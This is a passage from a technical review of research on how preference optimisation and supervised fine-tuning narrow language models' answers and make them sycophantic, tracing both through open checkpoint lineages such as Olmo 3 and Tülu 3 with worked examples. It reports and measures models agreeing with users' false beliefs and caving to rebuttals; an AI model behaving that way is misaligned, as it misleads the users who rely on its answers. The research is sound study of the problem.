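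Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and a 55 to 45 preference for agreement makes every agreeing answer score 0.20 higher in reward than every correction. At β = 10, the ideal model endorses the belief 65% of the time. If the starting model endorsed it only 1% of the time, the result would be 7%, because a model that is confident of the facts produces few agreeing answers for optimisation to promote.

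More optimisation pressure (a higher β) doesn't always mean more sycophancy, because at high β a few exceptional answers can outweigh the average. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user, each with a reward of 1. The other half correct the user, and nine in ten of these earn 0 while one in ten earns 2. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at β = 1 its share rises to 62%. At β = 3 its share falls to 33%, because the exponential weighting gives so much weight to the few corrections that earn 2.

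The reward gap comes from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer in each such pair, then average them across pairs. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the gap between the average rewards for agreeing and correcting answers. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive as long as the average is positive and large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

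Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other one wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy, whereas a developer who only counted wins would expect it to increase.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. In the second case, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This fits the large margin for agreeable answers that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own questions, but that comparison did not test the conjecture. Covering both sides of an issue would not remove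 the bias, since raters can reward agreement with whichever side the user has taken.

### What the sycophancy experiments found

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models favour agreement. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question and added a wrong guess. For example, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, then said, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

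Answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than truthful ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, though the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. On most prompts, then, the reward models scored truthful answers higher, and optimisation should make a model less sycophantic.

The researchers tested that prediction with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. As N increased, the sycophancy rate rose on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and it fell on the other prompts. Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the result separates the effect of selecting for reward from the effects of training. If only one answer in five agrees with the user, but every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction, the best of eight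 answers will agree 83% of the time.

The researchers also compared an SFT checkpoint of a Llama 3 model with an RLHF version, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism because the overall change depends on the size of the reward gaps and on how often the SFT model already agreed. They also took both checkpoints from a public release instead of training one against the rewards they had measured.

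The 30% to 40% figure may also partly reflect style. The researchers gave the model different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, and the instruction to support the user may have made the tone warmer or more confident. They did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so the reward models may have been responding to style as well as agreement.

### Raters supply the lean, developers set the exponent

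With two possible answers, optimisation changes the log-odds of the first by β × log[p/(1 − p)], where the developer chooses β and p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. If raters are evenly split, β has no effect, and when β is close to zero, even a strong preference has little effect. Because the two terms are multiplied, the change cannot be divided into a part due to β and a part due to the raters. At β = 1, raters who split 55 to 45 would move an evenly split model to 55 to 45. If the model instead gives their favourite answer 88% of the time, the raters' preference alone does not explain the result.

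Those who hold preferences responsible can argue that preferences set the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of the preferences in the data, not a failure to model them. If raters like agreement, a reward model that learns this is modelling their preferences accurately.

GX-Chen and colleagues put more weight on the objective developers set, arguing that collapse is the expected result of optimising it correctly. Researchers disagree about which part of that objective is at fault. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because a single setting controls both how closely the model follows its starting point and how varied its answers are. They propose controlling the two separately.

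*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) blames mode collapse on maximising average reward. In its simplified model of training without a KL penalty, each answer gets a push equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. Suppose two correct answers earn 1 and appear 30% and 20% of the time, and wrong answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the pushes are 0.15 and 0.10, and the more common answer's lead grows even though the two are equally good. A KL penalty works against this, and at the ideal solution the two answers would return to their original ratio of 3 to 2. Whichever diagnosis is better, developers chose both the reward term and the KL penalty.

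Developers had reason to choose a high β, because a low one lets through answers that most raters rejected, and users would notice those answers sooner than a lack of variety.

Developers also decide how to pool raters. Suppose everyone is almost indifferent between A and B and picks A 55% of the time, or suppose 55% of people always want A and 45% always want B. Both cases produce the same pooled comparisons, and therefore the same reward gap and the same trained model. Answering A 88% of the time harms hardly anyone in the first case, but in the second it usually gives nearly half the population the answer they did not want. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the extreme case, in which the model ignores minority preferences, "preference collapse", and cites evidence that groups with little representation in the data lose the most.

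Developers often combine scores for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and style into one reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that, when the KL penalty is weak, the model concentrates on the answers that score best under the developer's weights. A user who weighs these qualities differently may then rarely see the answer they would like most.

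Responsibility differs somewhat between agreeing with users and repeating jokes. Raters compare individual answers, so they can see whether an answer agrees with the user but not whether the model tells the same joke fifty times. If they consistently favour agreement, that is some evidence that they like it, but choosing a familiar joke is no evidence that they want the model to keep repeating it.

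Even for sycophancy, developers could keep the raters' data and change the objective. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers is the smallest change that stops optimisation from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the example with a constant gap of 0.20, the penalty would be 0.20. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and they did not train a model with it.

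### Where the formula stops being a guide

The formula multiplies the starting probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. An answer that the starting model almost never gives needs a very high reward to become common. If flattery is rare before preference optimisation and frequent afterwards, the ideal solution requires a large reward gap, a high β or both. If the starting model already gives the same answer almost every time, optimisation may have contributed little to the loss of variety.

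Preference optimisation doesn't necessarily narrow a model's answers. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the reward, the starting model and the human answers together determine whether the ideal model's answers are less varied than people's. Suppose a starting model names oak 95% of the time and maple 5% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer maple because it is less obvious. At β = 7, the ideal model names oak 53% of the time, so its answers are far more varied than the starting model's. At β = 20, it names maple more than 99% of the time, so its answers are narrow again.

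Skobelev and colleagues also divide the gap between a trained model's rate of repetition and people's into two parts. One part comes from imperfect training, and more data will shrink it under suitable conditions. The other is the gap between the ideal model and people, which can remain however much data the developer collects. Measuring the finished model's repetition does not show which part is responsible for the gap.

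Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, so a model may be more or less varied than the formula predicts. A developer may stop early, which leaves the model closer to where it started. Training can also overshoot, because no real model can represent every probability distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines tasks where each answer is either valid or invalid. When β is high, even a small increase in the share of valid answers outweighs a large departure from the starting model. If training can't produce the ideal varied model, a model that repeats a single valid answer can then score better than one that gives many different answers and occasionally makes a mistake.

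## Finding the training stage at which answers lose variety

Preference optimisation can magnify a small majority among raters, but a model's answers may have lost most of their variety before that stage. To find out when this happened in real models, researchers use a checkpoint lineage, which consists of the base model and the version saved after each stage of post-training. They give each checkpoint the same prompts, sample many answers with the same settings, and measure how much the answers vary. They attribute any drop in variety between two neighbouring checkpoints to the training stage between them.

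Few developers release intermediate checkpoints, so most of the evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the institute published every checkpoint and the training data.

RLHF used to be the obvious explanation for the loss of variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that it made a model's summaries much less varied than SFT did, but they did not compare either model with the base model, so they could not tell how much variety SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, measured the effect of each stage and found that SFT and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety.

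### Losses at every stage of OLMo 2

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a test of OLMo 2, the institute's previous model family, in which each checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model answered 300 prompts ten times. The answers became less varied at every step, first after SFT, then after DPO, and then after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The researchers had registered their prediction of these declines beforehand.

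Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, saw the same pattern in a different test. They told models how often to give each answer, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and repeated the request 200 times. Their error score is the share of answers that would have to change for the results to match the instruction. For OLMo 2 it was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning, so SFT and DPO raised the error by about the same amount. The test measures whether a model can vary its answers on request, which may differ from how much it varies them by default.

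Extra training alone does not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions more tokens than its base model, with no instruction data among them, and its error was slightly lower (0.168 against 0.203). The instruction-tuned version of the same base model reached 0.540. Mistral-7B's error rose from 0.20 to 0.45, although public descriptions of its post-training mention SFT and no RLHF. Jang and colleagues also took the changes that SFT had made to OLMo 2's weights, scaled them to different sizes, and added them to the base model. The error rose from 0.236 with none of the changes to 0.317 with all of them and 0.410 at 125%.

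### Three lineages from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Both were trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

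The researchers tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including news summaries, maths problems, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. Their main measure of variety is one minus the mean pairwise embedding similarity. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

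| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of variety happened at SFT, before any stage that used comparisons between answers. In Instruct, DPO also caused a large share of the loss. These are averages, and some tasks differed greatly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Think lost the most variety on questions that invite common misconceptions (79%) and questions about contested values (78%).

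The stories became less varied in content but more varied in wording. By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 stories were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. In Think, a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether written reasoning was making the Think models' answers alike. When they made the models skip the reasoning, accuracy fell by as much as 32% on some tasks, but variety hardly changed, so the loss of variety comes from what the models learned, not from the format of their answers.

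Reinforcement learning can leave variety nearly intact, as RL-Zero's 93% shows, but a developer might not get a good assistant by dropping SFT and DPO. The RL-Zero models kept many of the base model's weaknesses. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and a model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only half the time.

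### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 attempts right, and Think got about 15.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the variety lost by removing errors from real narrowing, which is a loss of variety among correct answers. They used six tasks where a program can check the answer, and measured the drop in variety over all answers and over the correct ones only. For example, if variety fell by 0.20 over all answers and by 0.12 over correct ones, 60% of the loss would be real narrowing and the rest would come from removing errors. Real narrowing made up 83% of the loss on a test of following formatting instructions and between 57% and 64% on maths. It made up 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another.

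Researchers can't make this split for stories, advice and contested values, where convergence matters most, because there are no correct answers to select. Story quality did improve by one measure, since the judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the judge was a language model, and such judges tend to favour predictable text.

### Whether the method or the data caused the loss

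Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but they did not lose about the same amount of variety at SFT, so imitating examples does not narrow every model equally. Think learned from 2.3 million answers, mainly from two models, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Instruct learned from 2.2 million examples from a broader mixture that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data influenced the stage at which the models lost variety.

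The comparison has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. The developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model that had just finished SFT, rather than from the base model. Variety therefore fell from 100% to 38% during Think's SFT, rose to 62% during Instruct's own SFT on the broader examples, and then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. The 38% loss in the table is the net result of a 62-point loss and a 24-point gain.

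This strengthens the case for data in one way, because SFT reduced the variety of the model's answers the first time and increased it the second, so the method has no fixed effect. But nobody trained the base model on the Instruct examples alone to see how much they would have reduced variety. The model had also already lost so much variety that it may have had little left to lose, and almost any change in training data might have increased it.

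The difference at DPO is also hard to interpret. DPO removed only about 11% of the variety remaining in Think, compared with 37% in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think lost little because it had little variety left, but this does not by itself explain why it lost a smaller share. They add that DPO has a weaker effect when a model's answers are already similar, which could explain the smaller share. The DPO data differed too, because Instruct's included pairs that a GPT model had judged.

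Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, isolated the effect of SFT by including three models with no previous post-training. Variety narrowed in these models too. They propose that a model trained on a small set of examples ignores the rare patterns in it and forgets some of what it learned from its original training text. Both could happen with any examples, so the choice of examples is probably not the whole explanation. However, Skobelev and colleagues' small models came close to human levels of variety when trained on human answers, which would be hard to explain if imitation always reduced variety.

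Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the same set of about 15,000 questions with answers from people, from one Llama model, or from four models by different developers. They then measured how predictable each fine-tuned model's answers were to the original Llama, on a scale where 1 means completely predictable and higher scores mean less predictable. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on one model's answers, 1.38 after training on four models' answers, and 2.68 after training on people's answers.

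Using four teachers worked better than using one, but still fell far short of using human writers. Llama had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show what each kind of data would do to a base model. The score also measures variety only indirectly, by how far the answers differed from Llama's usual patterns.

Think and Instruct ended up close together, at 38% and 34%, despite taking different routes. Karouzos and colleagues infer that data determines how quickly a model reaches a floor but not how low the floor is. Two lineages from one base model are limited evidence for that claim. The similar results could also mean that the base model was already more likely to give certain answers.

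### Whether SFT reveals convergence or creates it

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the base model already favours certain answers because of the text it learned from, and that SFT reveals and magnifies this tendency.

They began with the 100 open-ended queries that Jiang and colleagues had used, and drew 50 answers to each from every post-training checkpoint of two Olmo 3 models and two Tülu 3 models. The Allen Institute made the Tülu 3 models by applying its own post-training to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The table gives the mean similarity of a model's answers to the same query.

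| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is well established after SFT and that later stages add modestly to it. This describes Olmo 3 well but fits Tülu 3 less well, because DPO removed about a third of Tülu 3's remaining variety (for the smaller model, one minus the similarity fell from 0.294 to 0.198). The smaller Tülu 3 model's similarity before DPO, 0.706, is also close to what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers that offered different ideas, so that model may not have converged very much by then. The queries that produced the most uniform answers after one stage nearly always did so after the next, so later training seems to have strengthened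 existing tendencies more than it introduced new ones.

The table leaves out the base models because they need special prompts before they will answer. It therefore can't show whether SFT introduced the convergence or the base models already had it. Fortier and colleagues ran their own SFT on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, using 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught the model the format "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images that the model later favoured for them. The trained model still had favourites, such as a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia and a shadow for doubt. Across the five topics, the most common image made up 39% of the answers on average.

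Next the researchers inserted a single metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the inserted image was already the model's most common one, it rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When it was the sixth most common, it reached only 1% to 12%. The researchers also tried food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, nostalgia as a cupcake and hope as ice cream. The model did not learn to use any of these, although it had been trained on the exact prompt with the exact answer.

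But it did pick up the sandwich when the researchers repeated that example five to seven times. This result is in tension with their conclusion that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Seven examples are less than 1% of the training set, and the same habits recur far more often in real SFT data. For some coding problems, Olmo 3's developers collected up to 16 answers to the same prompt from the same model. A turn of phrase that the base model finds unlikely could become common if the models that write its training answers use it thousands of times. The experiment shows that SFT more readily teaches ideas the base model already finds likely, and that the others take more examples to teach.

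The final experiment used prompts, without further training, to get metaphors for time from three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. When the prompt introduced a metaphor and left the sentence unfinished, the answers varied, and included time as a rubber band and as a worm. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." in front made the answers less varied. Llama compared time to a river 87% of the time, while Olmo and Qwen called it a thief 85% and 76% of the time. Putting three familiar metaphors before the unfinished sentence had a similar, though usually weaker, effect.

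So a base model can converge without any post-training, but how far it converges depends on the prompt. When the prompt gave one set of well-known metaphors as examples, 82% of the model's metaphors for time compared it to a river and 17% to a thief. With less conventional examples, rivers fell to 27% and thieves to 2%, and the rest were spread over 26 other images. The base model has learned to continue both clichéd and unusual writing, and post-training makes one of these the default.

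### Testing the claim against the Olmo 3 lineages

Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of SFT examples matters a good deal, since a second round of SFT on different examples brought back about 40% of the variety that the first had removed. The choice should matter little if SFT only uncovered what was already there. Fortier and colleagues' own models also suggest that SFT does more than that, since it changed the Llama model's favourite image for three of the five topics. With the helpful opening, the base model's favourites were a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and light for hope. After SFT they were a photograph, a map and a compass. The favourites for the other two topics, the river and the shadow, stayed the same.

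The similar end points of Think and Instruct and the stable ranking of queries both fit the idea of a hidden leaning better. The two papers also measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues compared finished assistants with a base model under ordinary prompts. Some of the base model's variety under those prompts consists of failures to do the task, so this comparison probably overstates how much variety post-training removes. Fortier and colleagues compared finished assistants with a base model they had made to sound like an assistant. This may understate the loss, because establishing that manner of speaking is part of post-training.

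Most plausibly, the base model supplies the possible answers, and the examples determine which one becomes most common and by how much. This gives the developer a larger role than the word "reveal" suggests. A base model that can write both rivers and worms has no single answer yet, and users would get either one depending on how they asked.

### The confound of model-written answers

A drop in variety at SFT may still result from raters' preferences, even though SFT contains no comparisons. Other models write many of the example answers, and those models have usually been through preference training of their own. If people had written the examples, the drop would rule out raters' preferences as the cause.

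Suppose raters at company A prefer one style of answer to another by 55 to 45, and its starting model uses both equally often. In the formula for the ideal model, where a larger β means more optimisation pressure, β = 10 makes the company's model use the favoured style 88% of the time. Company B then uses that model's answers for SFT, and its own model also learns to use the style 88% of the time. A researcher who examines company B's checkpoints will see a jump from 50% to 88% at SFT and conclude that raters had nothing to do with it, although the preference of company A's raters caused the whole jump. If company B then runs its own preference optimisation, with the same β and raters who have the same slight preference, the figure rises to 98% because the preference has been applied twice.

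Olmo 3 could easily fit this pattern. Its Think examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and its Instruct examples came partly from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The steep loss of variety at SFT may therefore include narrowing that happened earlier, at another company. To remove the most obvious traces of the teachers, Ettinger and colleagues filtered out examples that mentioned other model developers or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous family, describes a similar step after some models began their answers with "As an AI language model...". Such filters can remove a teacher's name or a stock phrase, but not subtler habits such as a preference for rivers.

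The label on the DPO (direct preference optimisation) stage can be just as misleading. For Think, the developers produced the preferred answers with Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones with Qwen3 0.6B. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and no person or judge compared the two. The model may, however, have picked up the preferences of several companies' raters in the earlier SFT stage.

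Even a base checkpoint can have had some assistant-style training. Towards the end of base training, Olmo 3's developers included instructions and written reasoning to prepare the model for later training. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar in Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other base models before its answers converged. When a base model becomes repetitive after "Sure! Happy to help.", it may therefore be repeating human clichés or imitating assistant text from its training data.

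Kirk and colleagues' early results hint that variety depends on who wrote the answers used for SFT. In their summarisation task, the SFT model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and RLHF then reduced variety sharply. They also tested models that follow general instructions, using SFT answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already trained with RLHF, and found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. The SFT model may have already learned to give less varied answers from text-davinci-003, leaving less variety for RLHF to remove. The researchers suspected that the cause was their measures, which suit short texts better than long answers. Nobody has separated the two explanations.

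To test whether raters' preferences enter through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), researchers would have to train three copies of the same base model on the same questions, one with answers from people, one with answers from a model without preference training, and one with answers from a model with it. If the third copy lost much more variety than the second, the preferences would be entering through SFT. Schaffelder and Gatt came closest to this experiment, but they started with a model that had already been through preference training.

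### Why different developers' models end up alike

Comparing a model's checkpoints from successive stages of training shows when its answers began to lose variety, but not why models from different developers give similar answers. In a comparison covering 13 languages, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that answers from different models varied more than answers from the same model, but less than answers from different people. Mean similarity was 0.857 for the same model, 0.750 for different models and 0.657 for different people.

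Similar base models explain part of this. With the helpful opening, Llama, Olmo and Qwen all most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, though different organizations had trained them separately. Their metaphors for time differed. Fortier and colleagues print one metaphor about time from each of the 12 post-trained checkpoints in their study, and all 12 compare time to a river. This is unsurprising for Tülu 3, because its Llama base model already used rivers most often, but Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model had called time a thief in 85% of its answers. Post-training appears to have replaced that cliché with the one other models use, and learning from those models' answers would have this effect. The evidence is weak because there is only one answer per checkpoint and the base model had a different prompt, so the change still needs to be measured over many answers.

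Shared teachers would also weaken the common argument that assistants from different developers behave alike because each developer separately discovered what users want. If four of five developers trained their assistants on the fifth's answers, there was only one discovery, and it may have come from a few hundred raters whom the fifth developer hired. The other four could reproduce those raters' taste without asking anyone. The largest companies don't disclose who or what writes their example answers, so outsiders can't tell how many independent decisions led to the similarity.

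With open models, researchers could look for the source of the similarity by comparing two developers' models at each training stage, instead of comparing one model's answers with each other. If the base models are already very similar, the common source is probably the text they learned from. If similarity jumps at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and jumps most for pairs trained on answers from the same teacher model, the models are copying the same answers.

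## Finding the training stage at which sycophancy appears

Researchers have also traced sycophancy through the open checkpoints, and they disagree about it more than about lost variety. Different teams place its origin in base training, SFT or preference optimisation, sometimes after testing the same models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they asked the models and what they counted as sycophancy.

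### An early dispute over base models

For several years, the usual explanation for sycophancy was that raters reward agreement. Its best-known source is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five leading assistants across four kinds of task. Sharma and colleagues also analysed the human comparisons in HH-RLHF and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

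Raters' choices could therefore push a model towards agreeing with users. But Sharma and colleagues began with models that had already learned to follow instructions, so they could not tell how sycophantic the base models had been.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested for sycophancy with prompts in which a user describes their background and opinions, then asks about a matter on which people disagree. Large base models already tended to side with the user, and RLHF neither strengthened nor weakened the tendency. Wei et al. (2023) also found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning increased it. But when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reran part of the Perez test on OpenAI's models in 2023, the base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only the later instruction-tuned models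 clearly agreed with the user.

### Three lineages and three benchmarks

Yang and colleagues returned to the question by running three tests on each checkpoint from three open lineages: Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B.

SycEval tested sycophancy about facts, using 500 maths and 500 medical questions. When a model answered correctly, GPT-5.5 wrote rebuttals arguing for a wrong answer, some backed by an invented expert or citation. The score is how often the model then changed its correct answer to an incorrect one. The test of opinions came from Perez and colleagues, and a score of 50% means that the model sides with the user half the time. The social test, from *Social Sycophancy*, measured how often a model validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted a questionable premise. All scores in the table are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

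| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Facts | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Facts | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
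| Social | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the score after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in another four and left one unchanged. Yang and colleagues conclude that base training and SFT produce most of the sycophancy, and that preference optimisation has a secondary and inconsistent effect.

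The social scores support this best, since SFT raised them by 27 to 35 points in every lineage. The factual scores are harder to interpret. Base models did worst on them, but the researchers had to give base models a plain transcript instead of a chat, and the transcript ended with "Revised Answer:". Because a base model predicts text, it could continue that with a different answer whether or not it had learned to defer to people.

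The drop in factual sycophancy at SFT also combines two opposite changes. In Tülu 3, the rate fell from 54.6% to 27.6% on maths but rose from 61.2% to 79.6% on medicine. The other two lineages changed in the same directions. SFT may simply have made the models better at school maths, and so harder to talk out of a correct answer.

Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They defined a "sycophancy direction" as the average difference between a model's internal activations when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and scored each training example by how far it pointed in that direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same in SmolLM3, SFT examples scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference examples scored higher in Olmo 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model family were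 all SFT datasets.

This evidence is weaker than the benchmark scores. For both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset consisted of maths problems about invented people. In a typical problem, a farmer named Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cattle and decides to weigh his own. The problem contains no flattery. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may represent a friendly style as well as sycophancy. When they added the direction to the models' activations, judged sycophancy rose by more than 20 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but by less than one point in Olmo 3.

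### The case for preference optimisation in the same data

The paper's title, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, overstates its results. DPO raised Tülu 3's score on opinions by 7.2 points, a third of the total rise from the base model to the finished one. The 92% figure also makes SFT's share look larger than it is, because a model that leaned neither way would score 50% on that test. Measured by the excess over 50%, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint was 83% as sycophantic as its DPO checkpoint.

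The social average leaves out the measures on which DPO had its largest effects. On Reddit posts whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong, DPO increased the share of answers that avoided direct guidance by 18.1 points in Olmo 3 and 15.7 points in Tülu 3. It also made Olmo 3 less likely, by 17.2 points, to accept the author's framing of events. DPO therefore made Olmo 3 more sycophantic on one measure and less sycophantic on the other.

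In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data were further along the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. The doubts about that direction apply here too. But if the difference is real, counting examples understates the influence of preference data, because DPO learns from the contrast within each pair. A small, consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers could have a large effect even if neither answer looks sycophantic.

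All three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently to each stage. The largest rise in Olmo 3's score on opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference optimisation (DPO), during reinforcement learning.

### Gap, push and flip

Counting changed answers also fails to separate a user's influence on a model from the model's initial certainty. A suggestion can influence two models equally but change only the answer of the less certain one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured certainty and influence separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*.

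They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability the model gave to each letter, first with the question alone and then with a suggestion in front of it, such as "I think the answer is B". From these they calculated three quantities:

- The **gap** is the log of the probability of the model's original answer minus the log of the probability of the suggested answer. It measures how firmly the model prefers its own answer.
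- The **push** is the gap before the suggestion minus the gap after it, or how much of the model's lead the suggestion removed.
- A **flip** occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's most likely answer. This requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model and its post-trained version both answer a question correctly, and a user then suggests the same wrong answer to each.

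| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 60% | 98% |
| Probability of the suggested answer | 20% | 0.5% |
| Gap before the suggestion | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Push | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Gap after the suggestion | −0.4 | 2.3 |
| Result | Flips | Keeps its answer |

The suggestion shifted the post-trained model twice as much as the base model, but only the base model changed its answer. A researcher who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the model less sycophantic.

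Real models show the same pattern. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) on four sets of questions. Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice by a factor of 2 to 20, although accuracy on three of the four sets changed by only a few points. The finished models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models after a single suggestion, even though they gave the suggestion no less weight. Their greater certainty also makes their wrong answers harder for users to correct.

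### Two behaviours with different origins

Yao and colleagues conclude that the word sycophancy covers two behaviours. One is deferring to a claim in the prompt, which base models already do. The other is giving up an answer when the user objects, which arises in post-training.

For the first, they varied who made the claim and how. The claim could be a user's guess, a user's firm assertion, or a statement from a professor or from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time." They then ranked the sentences by how strongly each one swayed a model, and checked ten comparisons, such as whether the professor ranked above the unreliable stranger. The order was the same for the base model and the finished model trained from it in 196 of 200 cases. Base models evidently learn from ordinary text to give some speakers' claims more weight than others'.

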